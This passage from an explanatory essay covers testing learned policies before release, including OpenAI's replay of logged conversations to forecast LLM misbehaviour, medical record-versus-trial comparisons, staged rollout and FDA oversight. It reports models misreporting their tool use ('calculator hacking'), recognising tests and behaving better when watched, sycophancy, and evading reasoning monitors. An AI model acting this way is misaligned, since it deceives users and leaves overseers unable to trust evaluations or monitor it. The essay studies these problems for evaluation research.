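3. Another language model checks the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds.
4. After release, the researchers check real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

Having the new policy reply to logged conversations avoids much of the difficulty with hospital logs, because researchers can see what it does instead of inferring it from the old policy's actions. If the reply is itself the misbehaviour, as with hateful text, they can count it directly. They still can't see how the user would have reacted to the new reply.

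In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for three of the models. Forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

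The table compares some of the results with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Observed and simulated rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour and models | Observed rate | Simulated rate | Failures on difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 11.4 → 38.0 | 12.2 → 20.2 | 11.7% → 15.9% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
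| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |

Both tests predicted the rise in hateful content, but only the simulation predicted the fall in violent wrongdoing, and neither predicted the rise in sexual content. Across 13 cases where the rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts did so seven times.

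The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were better than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better on average. Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and choosing those cases afterwards guarantees that the simple assumption is wrong by at least that factor in every one. The blood-pressure index's developers made their alarm look better in a similar way when they used outcomes to choose test cases.

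The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the software used for the simulation and the live system, which they say they have since fixed. They estimate that without these differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, and found that the audit would have revealed the problem before release.

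The main GPT-5.4 forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved its method and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody looked at the observed rates until the next day, so the new forecasts were still a fair test. The original forecasts were also no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same.

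### What a replay can't show

Each replay covers only one reply, so it can catch a model praising a reckless plan but not what follows. The user may then propose something worse, and the model may praise that too. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several turns, though they describe those experiments as preliminary. Replays also reveal a problem only if someone knows to look for it or the audit detects it. In April 2025, replayed conversations could have contained plenty of sycophancy without any of OpenAI's release tests measuring it.

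A sample of past conversations can also miss rare failures. If a disastrous reply occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Old conversations can't show what people will ask of a more capable model, either. Even a single model's misbehaviour rate often varied more over time than between successive models, partly because OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions.

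Outside researchers usually can't see a company's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, discuss using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' tests, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT logs. That is accurate enough for outsiders to roughly check a company's claims.

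Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model repeat the work on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff.

A judging model then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. At first, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. Its error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the tool simulator also had the original run, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. However, GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so the judge may have missed errors that a different model would detect. The original run is also less useful when the new agent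 takes a very different approach, which is when developers most need the test. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its safety report *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast for internal coding work.

### When a model can recognise a test

A drip controller calculates a dose from blood pressure readings, so the same readings produce the same dose in a test and at the bedside. A language model also receives clues about whether it is being tested, such as a task that looks like an exam, and it may behave differently if it recognises the test.

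Suppose a model misbehaves on 0.1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 2% of the others. If it correctly classifies 99% of the developers' tests, they will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.12%. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its rate in live use will be about 1.9%, 16 times as high. Running more of the same tests would make the developers more confident in their estimate without bringing it closer to the live rate.

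Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could recognise OpenAI's tests. They asked separate copies of the model whether each conversation or task was real or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for references to how people were overseeing it.

| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
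| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% | 76% |

The copies of GPT-5.2 relied mainly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions. A strong argument for using replayed conversations is that they lack most of these signs. But the first row measures whether a model can identify a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result.

An experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides stronger evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that researchers suppressed the model's internal signals associated with recognising tests, and that in some cases it then misbehaved more often. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

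Training can make a model recognise tests more often. Apollo Research tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Its head says in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of the training meant to make OpenAI's o3 model behave better at least doubled the signs that it recognised tests. Apollo later tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it recognised tests more often. Transformer reports that Apollo concluded the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether it was well behaved in general.

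The problem has continued with the newest models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of good behaviour but showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. The scores can't show whether he is right, because they would look the same if the model's behaviour hadn't changed, or if it had become worse but the model recognised more of the tests and behaved well in them.

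Developers can make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic rewrote test scenarios to be more plausible and filtered out unrealistic ones, which reduced signs of recognition across ten models. But researchers often detect recognition by reading a model's written reasoning, and this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests. A model that mentions tests less often may be recognising fewer of them, or may just be leaving that recognition out of its written reasoning.

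## What evidence is enough before a policy is given control?

Before a hospital or company lets a policy act, it has to decide how far to trust the policy's results on past data. The best evidence to guide that decision comes from medicine, where researchers have often compared estimates from patient records with the results of randomised trials. Nearly all of these comparisons concern a single treatment, usually a drug, so they are only indirect evidence about policies that make a sequence of decisions.

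### How often records and trials agree

*Agreement of treatment effects for mortality from routinely collected data* (Hemkens, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and Ioannidis, 2016) compared studies of patient records with later trials on the same questions. It covered 16 record studies that compared death rates, adjusted for recorded differences between patients, and came out before any trial on the same question. The 36 trials that followed, a median of three years later, included 17,275 patients. For five of the 16 questions, the record studies and the trials found effects in opposite directions. On average, the record studies' estimates were 31% more favourable to the treatments than the trials' estimates, measured by the odds of death (ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.65).

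Part of that figure could have come from the method. Some studies compared two active treatments, so either could be called "the treatment", and Hemkens and colleagues always chose the one that did better in the records. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and by chance one set of records gives an odds ratio of 0.8 and another gives 1.25. Swapping the treatments in the second study turns 1.25 into 0.8. If trials then correctly find a ratio of 1.0, both sets of records seem to have exaggerated the benefit, although their errors cancelled out before the swap.

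In *To coin a phrase*, Sterne (2018) describes the long argument that followed and the correction Hemkens and colleagues published that year. Without the swapping, the ratio for 15 of the questions was 1.38 (1.09 to 1.74). Sterne still objects that Hemkens and colleagues chose the new directions after seeing the results. The trials were also small, with 835 deaths in total, about 23 per trial, so chance could explain some of the disagreements.

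The swapping is a poor way to measure bias in records, but it resembles how people choose a policy. Anyone who adopts the option that looks best in the records should expect a smaller benefit than the records showed, just as the highest score among 50 policies usually overstates how well that policy performs.

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports more encouraging results from a later project, RCT-DUPLICATE, which tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. For each trial, the team copied the choice of patients, treatments and outcomes as closely as the claims allowed. The team registered its plan before analysing any outcomes, then matched treated and comparison patients on more than 100 characteristics. The correlation between the trial results and the claims results was 0.82 (0.64 to 0.91), and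 for 75% of the trials, the difference between the two was small enough to be explained by chance.

The table shows six of the trials. Values below 1 favour the drug under test.

| Trial | Condition | Trial result | Claims, unadjusted | Claims, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| CAROLINA | Diabetes | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
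| PRONOUNCE | Prostate cancer | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Adjustment removed most of the error for LEADER and HORIZON-PFT. For IMPACT, the trial showed a significant benefit, but the adjusted analysis of insurance claims showed significant harm. The correlation between trial and claims results was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16, but the team drew that distinction after seeing the results.

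RCT-DUPLICATE had several advantages over the studies that Hemkens and colleagues collected. Its team picked trials that looked possible to copy, and for all but CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE, the trial's result was already public. Copying a trial's design also avoids some common mistakes, such as immortal time bias, in which an analyst counts the time patients had to survive before starting a treatment as time on the treatment, which makes the treatment look safer. The two projects also used different measures, and RCT-DUPLICATE's correlation would have been just as high if every estimate from the claims had been 31% too favourable.

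*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is newer and broader than RCT-DUPLICATE, and its results are less encouraging. It compared 106 pairs of trials and emulations, including most of RCT-DUPLICATE's. The correlation between trial and emulation results was 0.58 (0.43 to 0.69) overall and 0.83 for the 62 emulations that most closely copied their trials. The emulations showed no clear bias on average (ratio 0.97, 0.92 to 1.03), but only half of the pairs fully agreed on whether the effect was statistically significant. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which pooled 29 earlier reviews, also found little average difference. In 17.6% of its comparisons, however, the observational and trial results differed significantly and were in opposite directions.

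Estimates from past data probably match live results less closely for learned policies than for emulated trials, which compare treatments that many patients received. A learned policy may choose a sequence of doses that hardly any patient was given, and its developers often picked it because its estimated performance was high.

### What each stage of testing can reveal

Developers can give a policy control gradually, and look for different faults at each stage.

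| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the logs | Actions too rare to judge, wrong times, missing confounders that experts can name | Confounders nobody thought of |
| Closed-loop simulation | Unstable control, errors that build up, broken safety limits | Whether real patients or machines respond like simulated ones |
| Shadow mode | Late or missing data, odd advice, too many alerts | The effect of acting on the advice |
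| Advice to staff | How often staff follow the advice and which errors they catch | Whether outcomes improve, unless there is a comparison group |
| Limited control with a fallback | How the real system responds to the policy's own actions | Rare failures, slow harm, behaviour outside the limits |
| Randomised comparison | Whether outcomes improve on average | Rare harm, results at other sites or after an update |

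A useful audit includes running the estimator on policies that are expected to do badly. If random doses score better than expert care, as they did in the sepsis evaluations by Zhiyao Luo and colleagues, nobody should rely on that estimator's scores from those logs. An audit can therefore give good reason to reject a policy, but not to approve one.

In a simulator, developers can make sensors fail, block the drip line or give patients unusual reactions to the drug. A policy that copes with many different simulated patients is a safer choice than one with a higher average score on a single type, because real patients will differ from all the simulated ones.

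Shadow mode catches faults that are hidden in a cleaned research dataset. For example, the logs may list a blood test under the time a nurse drew the blood, although the result reached the computer 40 minutes later. A retrospective test would then give the policy the result earlier than it would arrive in live use. But shadow mode is an open-loop test, so each new reading follows from the nurse's choice and not the policy's.

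A large number of decisions in a shadow test can also give false confidence. If a policy makes no dangerous recommendation in 3,000 independent decisions, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such recommendations is about 1 in 1,000. A drip controller that decides every seven minutes makes 3,000 decisions in about 15 patient-days. Decisions about the same patient are far from independent, so the evidence would be closer to a trial on 15 people.

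When staff can ignore a policy's advice, any benefit shrinks and becomes harder to detect. Suppose a policy would cut deaths from 20% to 18% if staff always followed it. A trial would need about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. If staff followed the policy for a random half of patients, deaths would fall only to 19%, and the trial would need about 49,000 patients. Researchers should record both the advice and what staff did, so they can tell whether a disappointing result came from bad advice or from staff not following it.

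Under limited control, the policy acts within narrow bounds, and a safe fallback takes over if it fails. A pump can return to its last approved rate and sound an alarm. A car on a motorway has no fallback that simple if the driver isn't watching. Researchers also have to include what happens after a handover in their evaluation. If nurses take over whenever a patient deteriorates, the hours under the policy's control will include mostly easy cases, and the policy will look better than it is.

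A randomised comparison can randomly assign patients, wards or periods of time to each policy. Assigning periods suits a policy that affects a whole building or changes how staff work. In the chiller trials, the old and new controllers ran on alternate days. Some policies can skip stages. Google could let each cooling model run a server floor for a day because engineers would soon notice a bad model and could switch it off.

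### Letting chance choose some of the actions

Logs are much more useful if some of the actions in them were chosen at random. Suppose doctors consider it safe to raise a drip's rate by either 5% or 10%. The software usually raises it by 10%, but in one case in twenty, chosen at random, it raises it by 5%. A sign the logs don't record, such as a patient's grey skin, can't affect that choice, so the two groups of patients differ only by chance. Adding a test signal to a heated tank works the same way. The software also records the exact probability of each action, which analysts otherwise have to estimate.

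Among 10,000 such cases, about 500 would get the smaller step. If 20% of those patients had a bad outcome, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from 16.5% to 23.5%. A million ordinary records would give a much narrower interval, but it might be centered on the wrong rate.

The best way to spread the random choices depends on what people want to learn. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study this for services that recommend music or podcasts. They simulated a service with 10,000 items and a target policy that chooses at random among each user's ten best. When the logging policy chose equally among all 10,000 items, they needed 100,000 records to estimate the target policy's value accurately. When it chose among the ten items that a rough model rated highest, they needed only 1,000. Those records would be almost useless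 for evaluating a policy that recommends other items.

If the target policy and the chance of success μ for each action are known, the estimate is most precise when

π_log(a | x) is proportional to π_target(a | x) × √μ(a, x)

Suppose a target policy recommends item A to 10% of users and item B to 90%, and users play A 90% of the time when it is recommended and B 10%. The formula recommends A to 25% of users instead. Testing with this split takes about a quarter fewer users than running the target policy itself to reach the same precision. Users also play 30% of the recommendations during the test, up from 18% under the target policy.

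But if the target policy always takes the same action in a given situation, as many dosing rules do, the best logging policy under the formula is the target policy itself, so choosing a different way to log data can't replace a live test. The formula also covers only statistical error, so in a hospital, doctors would first have to rule out any dose they thought unsafe.

Logs from ordinary A/B tests, which assign options at random in fixed proportions, can also help people decide whether a more complex adaptive experiment is worthwhile. Adaptive experiments change the proportions as results come in, and can favour different options for different people. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) simulated a treatment that raised the success rate from 10% to 80% in one group, made no difference in a second,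 and cut it from 80% to 10% in a third. Any fixed rule that treats everyone alike succeeds about 47% of the time. The adaptive policies came close to the best possible rate of 70%, and estimates from the A/B logs had predicted a clear advantage. When everyone responded alike, adapting to the individual did not improve results.

On real data, Alves and colleagues found a clear case for adapting in a large advertising dataset, but not in an email marketing experiment or a small job-training dataset. They describe their simulator as a best case because it used the same success rates that generated the logs. They also found that the logs were enough to tell adaptive policies from fixed ones, but not to rank the adaptive policies reliably. An adaptive experiment should still try every acceptable option occasionally, because otherwise its logs will stop covering the options it drops.

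Both studies concern single decisions. Randomising every decision in a long sequence helps less, because hardly any patients will get the full sequence that a fixed policy would have chosen. Researchers can instead randomise a few important decisions, or assign each patient to one of the two policies for the whole course of treatment.

### Monitoring after release

A policy that passed a trial can still get worse, and its accuracy is a poor warning sign because the policy's own effects can raise or lower it. The hospital has to monitor outcomes and compare them with what would have happened without the policy, which the previous year's figures can't show. Suppose the death rate falls from 20% to 18% after a policy's launch, but falls to 17% in a random group of patients who stayed on the old system. The policy is still probably causing extra deaths.

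That comparison group can be fairly small. If a hospital network treats 50,000 patients a year, about 20% of them die, and a random 10% stay under the old system, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates extends about 1.2 percentage points either way. Splitting the patients equally would reduce that to 0.7 points. The network could also use the group to compare a new version of the policy with the current one before switching everyone to the new version.

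Deaths take time to accumulate, so staff also need earlier signals, such as a change in the typical dose, more missing readings, or nurses overriding the policy more often. Each of these is a reason to investigate, though none shows that patients are worse off.

The hospital should write its stopping rule before launch, including who can switch the policy off and what replaces it. The rule has to account for repeated checks. If a policy makes no difference, analysts who test the accumulating data ten times at the usual 5% threshold have about a 19% chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once. A threshold of about 1% at each check brings that overall chance back to 5%. A hospital may reasonably accept more false alarms about harm than about benefit, because switching back to proven care usually has few drawbacks.

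### What the FDA asks for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including much of the software that guides treatment. It doesn't require a randomised trial for every device. Many makers use its 510(k) pathway, under which they must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Approving one version at a time works poorly for software that developers keep retraining. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) addresses this problem. When a maker applies to sell an AI device, it can include a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. The document's recommendations are not law. A plan can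 limit what changes, but if the maker tests each retrained version only on old records, those tests still have their usual weaknesses.

The FDA is still deciding how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the law firm Katten, the agency proposes to expect more of a device the more independently it acts and the more its output matters clinically. Makers would start with benchmark tests and then confirm the results in clinical use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the discussion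 paper isn't even draft guidance, so it imposes no requirements.

### Are trials too much to ask?

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

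Delaying a policy's use until a trial is finished can also cause deaths. In the trial of 12,000 patients, 6,000 would get the usual care. If the policy really cuts deaths from 20% to 18%, about 120 more of those 6,000 would die than if the policy had guided their care. A hospital with 1,000 suitable patients a year would need 12 years to run the trial on its own, and by then the developers would have replaced the software many times. Unlike a drug, a model may change during a trial, and a result for one version applies to the next only if the changes are small.

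But patient records have also strongly supported treatments that later proved useless or harmful in trials, including high haemoglobin targets in kidney disease. If the policy raises deaths from 20% to 22%, the same trial causes about 120 extra deaths in the group that gets it, but the policy is then stopped. Without a comparison group, the policy could go on causing deaths for years, because nobody can tell which of the patients who die would have lived under the old system.

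Much of the conflict disappears when a policy can't reach everyone at once. Installing software and training staff across 40 hospitals takes months, so some hospitals have to go first. If the network chooses the order at random, the hospitals still waiting provide a fair comparison, and the trial doesn't delay the rollout. A permanent comparison group also addresses part of the objection about updates, because it tests whichever version is in use. But it keeps some patients from a policy that may be better, which becomes harder to justify as the evidence of benefit grows.

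The amount of evidence needed also depends on how quickly a mistake would show and whether anyone could undo it. Developers of an automatic insulin system can learn a lot at little risk by giving it limited control. For a sepsis policy that aims to improve survival, the case for a randomised trial before wide use is much stronger.

Nobody knows what share of the policies that look good in the records go on to help patients, and the remaining disagreement is largely about that share. If it is high, insisting on trials leads to avoidable deaths, but if it is low, skipping them leads to more. Hemkens and colleagues could estimate something similar for treatments because trials had followed the studies of patient records. Too few learned policies have reached a trial to make such an estimate for them.
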